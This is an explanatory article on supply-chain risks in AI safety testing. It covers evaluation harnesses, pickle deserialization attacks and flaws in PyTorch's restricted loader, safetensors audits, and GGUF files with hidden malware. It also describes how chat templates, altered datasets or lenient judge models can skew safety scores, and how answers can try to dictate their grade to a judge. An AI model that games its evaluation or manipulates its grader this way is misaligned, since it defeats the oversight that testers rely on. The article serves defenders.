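# Supply-chain security of the models, code and datasets used in AI safety testing

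## What a safety test downloads and runs

A safety test gives a language model a set of prompts and judges the answers. Some tests look for dangerous knowledge or skills. Others, known as red-teaming, try to draw out answers that the model should refuse to give. In both cases, a program called a harness loads the model, sends the prompts, scores the answers and writes the report.

Very few testers write the harness, the model and the prompts themselves. They download most of this material from strangers, and the authors, maintainers and servers they rely on form a software supply chain. An artifact is any file that a test takes from elsewhere, such as model weights (the numbers that training produces), configuration, code, prompts or a software package. Supply-chain security means trying to ensure that each artifact is the one the tester meant to use and that it does no damage on the tester's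 machine.

Open models and datasets mostly come from a hub, a public site that hosts them, and the main one is the Hugging Face Hub. Whoever operates the Hub can in principle change what a download returns, so its owner is part of the supply chain. On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company that runs it for about $12.9 billion. The Hub then had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia still aims to close the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters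 reports*.

### One run from start to finish

*Inspect* is an open-source test harness from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute runs its own question-and-answer tests on it, as it explains in *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI*. Suppose a tester wants to know how often an open model on the Hub complies with harmful requests. An Inspect test has three parts: a dataset of prompts, a solver that sends them to the model, and a scorer that grades the responses. The tester starts it with a single command, such as `inspect eval arc.py --model hf/openai-community/gpt2`, which triggers many further steps.

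**Packages.** Before the first run, the tester installs Inspect with pip, Python's package installer, which fetches it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Running a Hub model locally also requires torch, transformers and accelerate. Each of these packages depends on others, which are installed too. All of this code runs with the tester's permissions.

Package maintainers often change their software by publishing new releases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases of Inspect between October 6 and October 31, 2026. Someone who installs Inspect without naming a version gets the newest one, so two colleagues who set up their machines a week apart may be running different versions. Legitimate updates can also change test results. One October release fixed two scorers that had awarded a perfect score whenever the reference answer reduced to an empty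 string. Another changed the order in which some tests present text and images, and the maintainers noted that baselines might shift on a rerun.

**Weights and configuration.** The model's name in the command consists of an account and a repository on the Hub, and the transformers package downloads the files in that repository. The weights are the largest part, and some file formats allow them to include executable code. A file in pickle, Python's format for saving objects, can contain instructions that run when it is loaded. Safetensors, a newer format, holds numbers and a description of them, with no executable instructions. Local runtimes such as Ollama more often use GGUF, which stores the weights and their metadata in a single file.

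The weights come with a configuration file, which describes the model's architecture, and usually a chat template. The template is a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* guide, Inspect uses the model's own template if there is one, though the tester can replace it or switch it off. The person who uploaded the model can therefore affect the wording of every prompt, even in a test that somebody else designed.

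Anyone with an account can post a copy or a modified version of a model, so the uploader may not be the company that trained it. A single target can also have several authors. For example, a tester using vLLM, a faster engine for running models, can load a base model from one repository and an adapter (a small set of changes to the weights) from another.

The owner of a repository can replace its files at any time, and a plain name normally fetches the latest version. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* says that the company's own harness defaults to the revision "main", the branch where an owner's newest changes usually land. Pinning an artifact to one exact version prevents later changes from reaching the test. An example in the *lm-eval* package description specifies a model at a named training checkpoint. This helps, but an owner can move a named branch. Only a commit identifier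 or a hash (a fingerprint computed from the contents) ties the test to particular files.

**Repository code.** Some model repositories also contain Python files, typically because the model has an unusual architecture that the transformers package does not yet support. This "remote code" runs on the machine of whoever loads the model. Inspect refuses to run it unless the tester sets `trust_remote_code`, because, as the UK AI Security Institute explains, "the model author can run arbitrary code in your evaluation process". Lighteval also leaves the option off by default. LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used open-source program, has a flag for the same purpose, listed in its *CLI Reference*, and a separate flag for acknowledging the risks of tasks that execute arbitrary Python.

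These switches rightly leave the decision to the tester, but they do not make it easier. A model that depends on its own code will not load unless that code runs, so the tester has to read the code, trust it, or leave the model untested.

**Prompts and test definitions.** The simplest dataset is a table with a column of inputs and a column of target answers or grading notes. Inspect can fetch a dataset from the Hub, and its loader specifies no revision unless the tester supplies one, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.dataset* reference. Datasets do change after publication. In December 2024 the institute, then called the UK AI Safety Institute, edited its AgentHarm dataset, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, on the Hub. One of the proposed edits removed outdated code. The edits weren't malicious, but a tester who downloaded the dataset before and after them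 would have received different files under the same name.

A dataset can contain code in two ways. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets* guide, some dataset repositories run Python on the tester's machine to assemble their files. Inspect blocks this code by default, and the institute advises allowing it only after reading it. Individual rows can also include a setup script, which runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that Inspect creates for the test.

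A safety test also runs a test definition, the Python file that joins the dataset, solver and scorer. Testers often take this ready-made too, since Inspect comes with more than 200 pre-built evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The library that collects them, *Inspect Evals*, now accepts code changes only from contributors its maintainers have approved in advance. This limits who can alter a test directly, but the prompts a test fetches may still be in a repository that belongs to someone else.

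The harness formats each prompt with the chat template, sends it to the model and collects the reply. If the test gives the model tools, such as a command line, the model may write and run programs. Inspect's sandbox is meant to contain those programs, but it does not cover the loading of the model, which happens earlier in the harness's own process. A tester who uses the sandbox may therefore still have no protection against malicious code in the model's files.

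**Grading.** Marking free-text answers by hand is slow, so most harnesses can use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful or correct. One configuration in Inspect's documentation uses a large Llama model to grade a smaller one, and both run on the tester's own servers. In this setup, the tester also downloads the judge, which has its own weights, template and owner.

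The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* guide explains that if the tester doesn't name a judge, the built-in scorers use the model under test, which then grades its own answers. A tester can require a separate judge, and Inspect then stops with an error if none is set. The judge also reads text that outsiders wrote, because its prompt contains the question from the dataset and the answer from the target. Inspect takes precautions against an answer that tries to dictate its own grade. For example, it puts a fresh random code on the markers around each field, so that text inside an answer cannot pass for the end of the answer. It also rewrites exact copies of the fixed markers used by older templates when they appear in the question or the answer, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as only a partial defense.

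Model graders make mistakes even when no one attacks them. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes their reliability as mixed, with possible systematic biases that vary by type of response, scoring method and subject.

The harness computes its headline number from the judge's verdicts. In red-teaming this is usually the attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew an answer scored as harmful. If the judge marks 60 of 400 answers as harmful, the rate is 15%. If it had marked 20 of those 60 as harmless, the rate would be 10% for the same behavior. When Inspect cannot read a grade in the judge's reply, it leaves that answer out of the averages.

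**Logs.** Finally, Inspect writes a log of the settings and every prompt, answer and score, by default to a folder named `logs` beside the test. Scores can be edited afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide shows how to correct one with a function that keeps the old value and records who changed it and why. But the log is an ordinary file, so anyone who can write to the folder can alter it without using that function.

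Test logs also become supply-chain artifacts when testers exchange them. Retrying an interrupted test from its log runs code that the log names, and the UK AI Security Institute tells users to retry only logs they trust. Some simpler operations carried a similar risk until October 2026. The institute says that, since a release on October 28, recomputing, editing or recovering a log no longer imports files that the log names, and that the next release fixed the same problem in the command that rescores a log.

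A run can thus take in all of the following. For anything on the Hub, "owner" includes everybody with write access to the repository.

| Artifact | Who writes it | Who can change it later | Data or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and supporting packages | Institutes, companies, volunteers | Maintainers, through new releases | Code |
| Test definition | Researchers | Maintainers of the collection | Code |
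| Weights | The developer, or whoever uploaded a copy | Repository owner | Data in safetensors; a pickle file can run code |
| Configuration | Same as weights | Repository owner | Data |
| Chat template | Same as weights | Repository owner | A small script that shapes the prompt |
| Remote code | Same as weights | Repository owner | Code, once the tester allows it |
| Prompt dataset | Researchers, often from another group | Repository owner | Data, sometimes with scripts |
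| Judge model | Another developer | Repository owner | Same as the target model |
| Log from another tester | Whoever ran the test | Anyone who can write to the file | Data, but a retry runs code it names |

A test of a closed model requires fewer downloads. The weights stay on the developer's servers and the tester reaches them over the internet, so the rows on weights, configuration, template and remote code don't apply to the target. The tester still downloads the packages, the prompts and possibly a judge.

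### What an attacker could gain

An attacker who controls one of these artifacts might have either of two goals, which call for different defenses.

Code that runs inside the harness can generally read whatever the tester can read, and a testing machine holds more sensitive data than most. Inspect reads its settings from a file named `.env`, and the sample file in the UK AI Security Institute's *Options* guide holds keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone who steals such keys can run up charges on the tester's accounts and may be able to use models that are closed to the public. The machine may also hold a Hub token for private models and datasets. LM Evaluation Harness can upload results to the Hub, and a thief with a token that permits this could publish under the tester's name. The log folder holds unpublished findings, perhaps about a model that its developer has not released.

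An attacker may also want to change the test's result. A developer, for example, might want a dangerous model to look safe, or a rival's model to look dangerous. This does not require running any code on the tester's machine. A chat template that words the prompt differently, an altered set of questions or a lenient judge can each shift the attack success rate, even when the files contain no malware for antivirus software to detect and no keys are stolen.

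An attacker who takes over the machine can also rewrite the test scores, but altering a dataset does not let an attacker read the machine's keys. Isolating the machine perfectly, with no credentials on it and no network connection, removes most of the danger from a takeover but hardly any of the danger of false scores.

### Why testers are exposed

Testers can't fully follow the standard advice to companies, which is to download models only from publishers they trust, because doubts about a model are often the reason for testing it. They may load a new release before anyone else has examined the files, and new architectures are the most likely to need remote code. They also load models that are unsafe on purpose, such as versions modified to stop refusing harmful requests, or models in which researchers have planted a hidden behavior to see whether a test can find it.

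A model's bad behavior in conversation is a poor guide to whether its files are safe. A model that readily explains how to make a weapon may come as a clean safetensors file, and a well-behaved one may come in a pickle file that steals passwords. But a team that works through dozens of obscure repositories has many more chances to download a malicious file than a company that picks one well-known model and keeps it. For convenience, the team also does this work on machines that hold keys to several providers, since it needs access to every model it compares and the judge is often a commercial model that needs its own key.

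## How loading pickled weights can run code

A pickle file can run code because it stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. The format lets a programmer save almost any object with one line of code, which is why PyTorch's developers used it to save models.

### A pickle file as a small program

Python's pickle module contains a simple interpreter, which *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. It reads one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate values on a stack, where each new value goes on top. For example, to rebuild the pair (1, 2), it puts 1 on the stack, then 2, then replaces both with the pair. The final instruction, `STOP`, returns the value on top.

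Plain numbers, text and lists need little more than this, but a calendar date needs more because the Pickle Machine has no instruction for making one. Python defines dates in a separate module, datetime, so when it saves a date, it saves the name of that definition and the data to pass to it. According to Python's *datetime.h*, the data for a date takes up four bytes: two for the year, one for the month and one for the day. March 14, 2025 becomes 7, 233, 3, 14, since 7 × 256 + 233 = 2025. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the file then loads as follows.

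| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push the text "datetime" | "datetime" |
| 2 | Push the text "date" | "datetime", "date" |
| 3 | `STACK_GLOBAL`: take both texts, import the thing with that name, push it | the date class |
| 4 | Push the four bytes | the date class, the bytes |
| 5 | `TUPLE1`: wrap the bytes as a list of arguments | the date class, the arguments |
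| 6 | `REDUCE`: take both, call the class with the arguments, push the result | March 14, 2025 |
| 7 | `STOP`: return the top of the stack | (empty) |

Steps 3 and 6 are not specific to dates. `STACK_GLOBAL` imports whatever the two texts name, and `REDUCE` calls whatever lies beneath the arguments on the stack. By default, Python does not check whether the named function is related to rebuilding data. Whoever writes the file chooses the name and the arguments, so the same two instructions can call a function that deletes files or starts another program.

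The Pickle Machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but this hardly limits an attacker, because the functions it calls are ordinary Python functions that can do anything the user's account can do.

A pickle file doesn't need to contain the code of the function it calls. According to its documentation, Python's *pickle* module saves functions and classes by name only, so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. As a result, a malicious file can be very short, with just the name of a function already on the victim's machine and the arguments to pass to it.

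Library authors rely on the same mechanism. A class can have a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments when Python saves an object of that class. Python writes both into the file and calls the function when it loads the file. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose function reads weights from disk. But anyone can write these instructions into a file directly, so the person loading it has no guarantee that a legitimate `__reduce__` method produced them.

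*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third group of sensitive operations to importing and calling, made up of instructions that alter existing objects, for instance by adding an entry to a dictionary. These instructions normally fill in parts of the model, but they can also change objects that were in Python's memory before the load began.

Kellas and colleagues date public warnings about the risk of loading pickled files to 2011, and the pickle module's documentation opens with the advice "Only unpickle data you trust." It also suggests signing files to detect tampering. A signature can show that a file hasn't changed since its author signed it, but that doesn't help a safety tester who has no reason to trust the author.

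### From pickle to a PyTorch checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with other information from training. PyTorch's `torch.save` writes it as a ZIP archive, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The raw numbers go into a folder named `data`, with a separate file for each block. Next to the folder is `data.pkl`, a pickle program that rebuilds everything else: the names of the model's layers, the shape of each tensor (an array of numbers) and the block where each tensor's numbers are. The pickle program, usually a tiny part of the archive, is the part that can run code.

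Benign checkpoints also import and call functions, because rebuilding a tensor requires it. Kellas and colleagues counted the names that benign models from 16 libraries import and call. The 76 models from sentence_transformers, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, used five imports between them and called two. The 51 from YOLOv11, which recognizes objects in images, used 63 and called 11. A defense that banned all importing and calling would therefore block every ordinary checkpoint.

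Qin and colleagues divide loading into three stages. PyTorch finds the pickle program in the archive, the Pickle Machine runs it, and the resulting objects make up the model. A tester can inspect the working model only after the program has finished, and by then any malicious function in it has already run. This is true even if the load then fails with an error or the tester deletes the model without prompting it.

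Just viewing the contents of a pickle file can run code, because Python's command for displaying the object in the file loads it first. For files from untrusted sources, Python's documentation recommends `pickletools`, which lists the instructions without executing them.

File names don't reliably show which files contain pickle. PyTorch checkpoints usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`, but dill and joblib, two other common ways of saving models, also build on pickle (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*). Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files on the Hub that had suspicious extensions but no valid scan result. Of these, 685 used pickle and 580 did not, and they could not access the remaining file.

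### What `weights_only` permits

A program can limit which functions a pickle file may use. PyTorch added an option for this, `weights_only`, to its `torch.load` function in late 2022. The option replaces the standard Pickle Machine with one that imports nothing and accepts only names on a fixed list. The original list, in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, covered simple values such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, as well as PyTorch's tensors and a few related types. That is enough for a state dict, a table that matches each layer's name to its weights, and PyTorch recommends saving models in this form.

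The loader rejects everything else, harmful or not. The date in the example above would fail to load because `datetime.date` isn't on the list. So would a checkpoint that stores a complete model object instead of a state dict, and many checkpoints that include arrays from NumPy, a widely used mathematics package. The error message suggests adding the missing name to the list or loading the file again with the restriction off. It warns that both options are only for people who trust what they are loading.

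Restricted loading was at first off by default. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that this would change, and turned it on by default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). The developer mikaylagawarecki announced the switch in *BC-Breaking Change* and cited a recent attack on a large training cluster. According to the post, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, had inserted code into model checkpoints.

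A program loses the new default's protection if it passes `weights_only=False` or supplies its own pickle module. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, explicitly turns the restriction off because its models would not load otherwise. A safety tester may never see this setting, since the call to `torch.load` is often deep inside somebody else's package. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library for attacking and defending models, also contains an unrestricted load.

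Testers can override such choices without editing the package by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes every call to `torch.load` use the restriction. This is a good precaution on a machine that loads unfamiliar models, but it does not affect code that calls Python's pickle module directly.

PyTorch also has a function that lists the names in a checkpoint that are not yet permitted, without loading the checkpoint. The tester can check these names before adding any to the permitted list. The function reads only what is written in the file, so it can miss types that the instructions create during loading.

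### Two flaws in the restricted loader

The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found two ways to bypass the restrictions in restricted loading. Each has a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalog of security flaws.

CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run code on the user's machine even when `weights_only` was on. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates it critical. The flaw affected PyTorch through version 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0 fixed it and also turned `weights_only` on by default, so people who relied on the new default were safe from this flaw. Those at risk included careful users of older versions who had turned the option on themselves, which PyTorch's own security documentation had described as safe.

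CVE-2026-24747 is a flaw that could let a specially made checkpoint corrupt the program's memory during a restricted load and potentially run arbitrary code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. A list of functions that a file may call can't be relied on to stop this kind of attack, because memory corruption interferes with the program that enforces the list.

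PyTorch released the fixed version, 2.10, on January 21, 2026, six days before the flaw became public. The default setting had been vulnerable for almost a year. A US government assessment dated January 30, 2026, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, records no exploitation but describes the possible technical impact as "total".

In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. A tester who installs PyTorch from Debian instead of PyPI could therefore have an unsafe loader even if their system is up to date.

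PyTorch's documentation now says that `weights_only` reduces the opportunities for attack, but that memory corruption may still be possible and a file can still crash or stall the program. PyTorch added these warnings in October 2025, three months before CVE-2026-24747 became public. The option is still well worth using because an attacker needs a flaw in PyTorch to get past the restricted loader, whereas the unrestricted one runs the attacker's code by design.

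### Popular models that still use pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at the 16,661 Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file. Many of these also had a safetensors copy of the weights. But users downloaded repositories that offered only pickle more than 400 million times a month, and these repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

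They then checked whether such models would load under `weights_only`. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that the default list would reject, so the restriction usually causes users no trouble. A rejection is only weak evidence that a file is malicious. One of the affected models, from flair, had more than a million downloads, and the researchers had to read both its pickle instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

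Newer repositories use pickle much less. Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age and identified formats from file extensions alone. Still, they suggest that developers are moving away from pickle while many older pickle files remain in use.

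Safety testers are likely to encounter more of these files than the 9.3% figure suggests, because they often test modified versions of well-known models. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released all three models in safetensors.

### A separate list for each library

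PyTorch uses the same list for every model. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader that works out a separate list for each library. They reason that a benign file from flair should need only the functions that rebuild a flair model, and that those functions can be identified from the library's source code.

PickleBall starts from the class of object that the library is supposed to return. If the class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method names, then examines the types of its arguments. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for each new class until none are left. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a user needs to repeat it only when the library changes.

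PickleBall produces two lists, one of names that a file may import and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For YOLOv11, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries. When a file imports something that isn't listed, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This allows models to load even if they contain, for example, leftover training information that isn't needed to run them.

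The researchers tested PickleBall and `weights_only` on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. Both blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), while `weights_only` loaded 157 (62.3%). Almost all of the difference comes from four libraries.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by `weights_only` | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
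| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall makes no difference for the eleven other libraries. It does worse on MeloTTS because two of those models load a second pickle file while running, and PickleBall blocked it.

The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of the 51 benign models that PickleBall rejected, and researchers disagree about why. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, where a model refers to a function by a shorter name than the library does. Better engineering could probably fix that. Qin and colleagues say that these models depend on customized functions, some of which could do harm if misused. If they are right, the problem is harder to fix, because PickleBall could load the models only by permitting functions that an attacker might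 also use.

The perfect score on malicious models is encouraging, but the test was easy. Two existing scanners had already identified 82 of the 84 models on the Hub, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. None was designed to defeat PickleBall. An attacker who knew the lists of permitted functions could try to do damage using only those functions, in an unintended order or with unusual arguments. Kellas and colleagues say PickleBall does not prevent this, though they knew of no such attack and leave open whether one is possible against either PickleBall or `weights_only`.

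PickleBall also takes more work than setting an option. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis could handle it. The user must also know which library a file belongs to and trust that library's code. PickleBall therefore suits a team that tests many models from a few established libraries, but does little for someone examining an unfamiliar model that comes with its own code.

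## Safetensors, GGUF and what a safer file format leaves open

A restricted loader still runs a pickle program and relies on a list to block the dangerous parts. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that contains no program. GGUF, the usual format for local runtimes, does not use pickle either. But a safe format for the weights does not make a model's configuration or chat template safe.

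### Inside a safetensors file

According to Hugging Face's specification, a safetensors file has three parts. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N. The next N bytes are a header in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The rest is tensor data. For each tensor, the header gives a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets, which mark where the tensor's data starts and ends. The offsets are relative to the start of the tensor data, not the start of the file.

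Suppose a file contains one tensor called "attention", an array with 2 rows and 3 columns. Each of its six numbers takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so the array occupies 6 × 4 = 24 bytes, from offset 0 to offset 24. The header could read:

`{"attention":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

That text is 65 bytes long, so the whole file takes up 8 + 65 + 24 = 97 bytes.

| Position in the file | Contents |
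|---|---|
| Bytes 0 to 7 | The number 65, which is the length of the header |
| Bytes 8 to 72 | The header |
| Bytes 73 to 96 | The six numbers, 4 bytes each |

A second array, with 2 rows and 2 columns, would add another entry to the header and 16 bytes of data, from offset 24 to offset 40.

In an example from Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, one tensor of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 3,072 bytes in total. Its offsets, 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, differ by the same amount. The example program gets this information from the Hub with two small requests, one for the header's length and one for the header. A tester can therefore check the names and shapes of a model's tensors before downloading any weights.

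Loading a safetensors file never calls a function named in the file. In a pickle file, text can name a Python function for the Pickle Machine to import and run. In a safetensors file, a tensor name such as "attention" is only a label, "F32" selects a number type that the library already supports, and the other entries specify which bytes to read. If somebody named a tensor after a dangerous function, the loader would treat that name as a label too. The drawback is that developers can save only a model's numbers in this format, not a complete model object.

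An attacker would therefore need a bug in the loader. Hugging Face wrote the Safetensors library in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the library also limits the header to 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot use up the machine's memory during parsing.

The loader also requires the tensors to fill the data section exactly. The first must start at offset 0, each of the others must start where the one before it ends, and the last must end at the end of the file. The loader would reject the example above if the file had a 98th byte, or if the offsets were 0 and 20, since an array of that shape needs 24 bytes. Without this rule, someone could append a second file to the first and produce a file that is valid in two formats. A tool that checks the file and a harness that loads it might then read different models.

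### What the auditors found

The rule about extra bytes came out of an audit of the library by the security firm Trail of Bits between March 20 and March 24, 2023. The audit was for Hugging Face, Stability AI and EleutherAI, the research group behind LM Evaluation Harness. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings. It rates three as medium severity, three as low and three as informational, and leaves one unrated.

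At the time, the loader checked that tensors followed one another but did not check for data after the last one. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors published their report as a file that opens both as a PDF and as a ZIP archive containing four example models. Hugging Face had corrected the loader by April 26, when the auditors reviewed the fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The unresolved finding was that the library accepts tensors with no numbers in them. Hugging Face tried to forbid these but reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

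Some of the fixes depend on other developers. JSON's rules do not specify what a program should do when a safetensors header contains the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, Python's own JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for Go keeps the first. Two independent safetensors loaders could therefore read different weights from the same file. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation, which helps only if developers of other loaders follow it. The auditors had also recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary layout in the next version, but in April 2026 Hugging Face still described the header as JSON.

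EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is a fair account of the loader, but the audit's unrated finding was about code execution in the safetensors project's script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors.

The audit is modest evidence by itself, because two consultants did it in a week, more than three years ago. The format's simplicity is a better reason for confidence, because it leaves few places for bugs in the code that loads the files.

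### How far developers have switched

In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined how older projects adopted the format. From 996,939 model repositories on the Hub in August 2024, they selected 1,032 that predated safetensors and were modified in 2024. Their owners had changed model files in 4,889 commits (saved sets of changes), and 418 of these (9%) added a safetensors file.

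Of those 418 commits, 95.7% came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion service. The service makes a safetensors copy of a PyTorch file and offers it to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Owners who accepted the copy kept their old PyTorch files in 394 repositories, or 98.7%. Anyone who downloads such a model is protected only if their software loads the safetensors copy. The transformers package does so when the safetensors library is installed, according to EleutherAI, but a program that specifies the older file by name will still load pickle.

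Across the whole Hub, the safetensors conversion service had converted models in 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of its pull requests, and 83.5% were still open. Acceptance rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, and many owners had never asked for one, so the low overall acceptance rate does not show that developers object to safetensors.

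Few owners explained their decision. Casey and colleagues found only 27 pull requests with two or more comments from people. The commenters mostly wanted to know whether the converted file worked. Some reported that it was corrupted, failed to load or performed worse than the original. One developer who had refined an existing model found that the converted file behaved like the unrefined one. Another questioned the purpose of the format, and a third valued it for loading faster, not for security. In discussions elsewhere, developers described trouble installing the library and saving and loading files, and one turned off safe saving because a model did not support it.

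Casey and colleagues suggest, based on complaints they collected, that saving a model in safetensors may sometimes damage it. They did not test the converted models, so their evidence does not establish this, and a faulty conversion script would produce the same complaints. Either way, a safety tester who converts a pickle file should compare the two copies' answers, because a conversion that changes the model also changes what the test measures.

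By April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face Hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). That month Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The safetensors developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may save models in the format.

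Pickle is still in use. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of the popular new repositories they sampled. Those repositories contained 9,544 pickle files. The most popular repository among them came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month, and others came from Nvidia and IBM. All of these repositories were created after June 2025, so the files are not just leftovers from before safetensors existed.

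### A weakness in the conversion service

Hugging Face's Safetensors conversion service was open to attack for a time. It had to load a pickle file to convert it, and it did so without restrictions. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published by the security company HiddenLayer in February 2024, showed that a malicious PyTorch file could run code on the service's machine.

That machine also held the access token of the bot account that sent the pull requests. An attacker with the token could have proposed changes to any repository in the name of an official Hugging Face account. An attacker could also have altered the running service to tamper with every model it converted afterwards. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organizations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them.

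HiddenLayer says it stopped after confirming the weakness and did not take the token. It found no sign of compromise in a widely downloaded Google model it used as an example, but it could not rule out an earlier attack on the service.

Dahlgren and colleagues had flagged this script eleven months earlier. They left the finding unrated because they did not know whether the Hub was running it. The developers added a warning and a request for confirmation, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved. A warning can help someone who runs the script by hand, but the online service accepted files from anyone and loaded them in the same unsafe way.

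The service now loads files with `weights_only=True`, according to the code Hugging Face has published. This fixes the original vulnerability, but the service still relies on PyTorch's restricted loader, so it needs a version of PyTorch without known flaws.

A hijacked service would still have produced valid safetensors files that were harmless to load, but the weights inside could have belonged to a different model. A tester who finds a safetensors file in a repository knows that it contains no executable code, but still has to find out who made it and what it was made from.

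### What the format does not cover

Safetensors covers only the weights. The configuration and any remote code are in separate files, as is the chat template, which is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, according to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Replacing pickle weights with safetensors leaves all of these files unchanged.

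The format also places no limits on how the model behaves. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models to have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The weights of such a model are ordinary numbers, so the safetensors loader accepts them.

Researchers have also hidden malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it hardly affects the model's answers. The malware doesn't run when the model loads, because another program would have to extract and run it.

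### GGUF puts the parts in one file

A GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata, a table of tensors, some padding and the weights, in that order, as Düzgün describes. The metadata includes the architecture's settings, the tokenizer configuration (which governs how the model divides text into units) and the chat template. This is convenient because a local runtime needs only one file, but it also lets whoever makes the file decide all of these things.

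Like a safetensors file, a GGUF file lists where each tensor's data is. A GGUF runtime such as llama.cpp reads the parts of the file that the header points to and ignores the rest, so a file with extra bytes after the last tensor loads without a warning, but the safetensors loader rejects such a file. The extra bytes do not run by themselves, but an attacker can store a program in them, and Düzgün found real malware there in November 2026.

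GGUF is the main format for quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hub, in about 180,000 repositories. GGUF accounted for roughly 89.5% of the Hub's quantized models. The companies that train models usually release them unrounded, and volunteers make the GGUF versions. A tester who wants a version small enough for one computer is therefore likely to download a stranger's file, with a chat template that the stranger could have changed.

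### Poisoned chat templates in the laboratory

Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. The first danger researchers identified was code execution. In 2024 Patrick Peng reported that llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, processed templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run Python code on the user's machine. The developers fixed this by restricting what templates could do.

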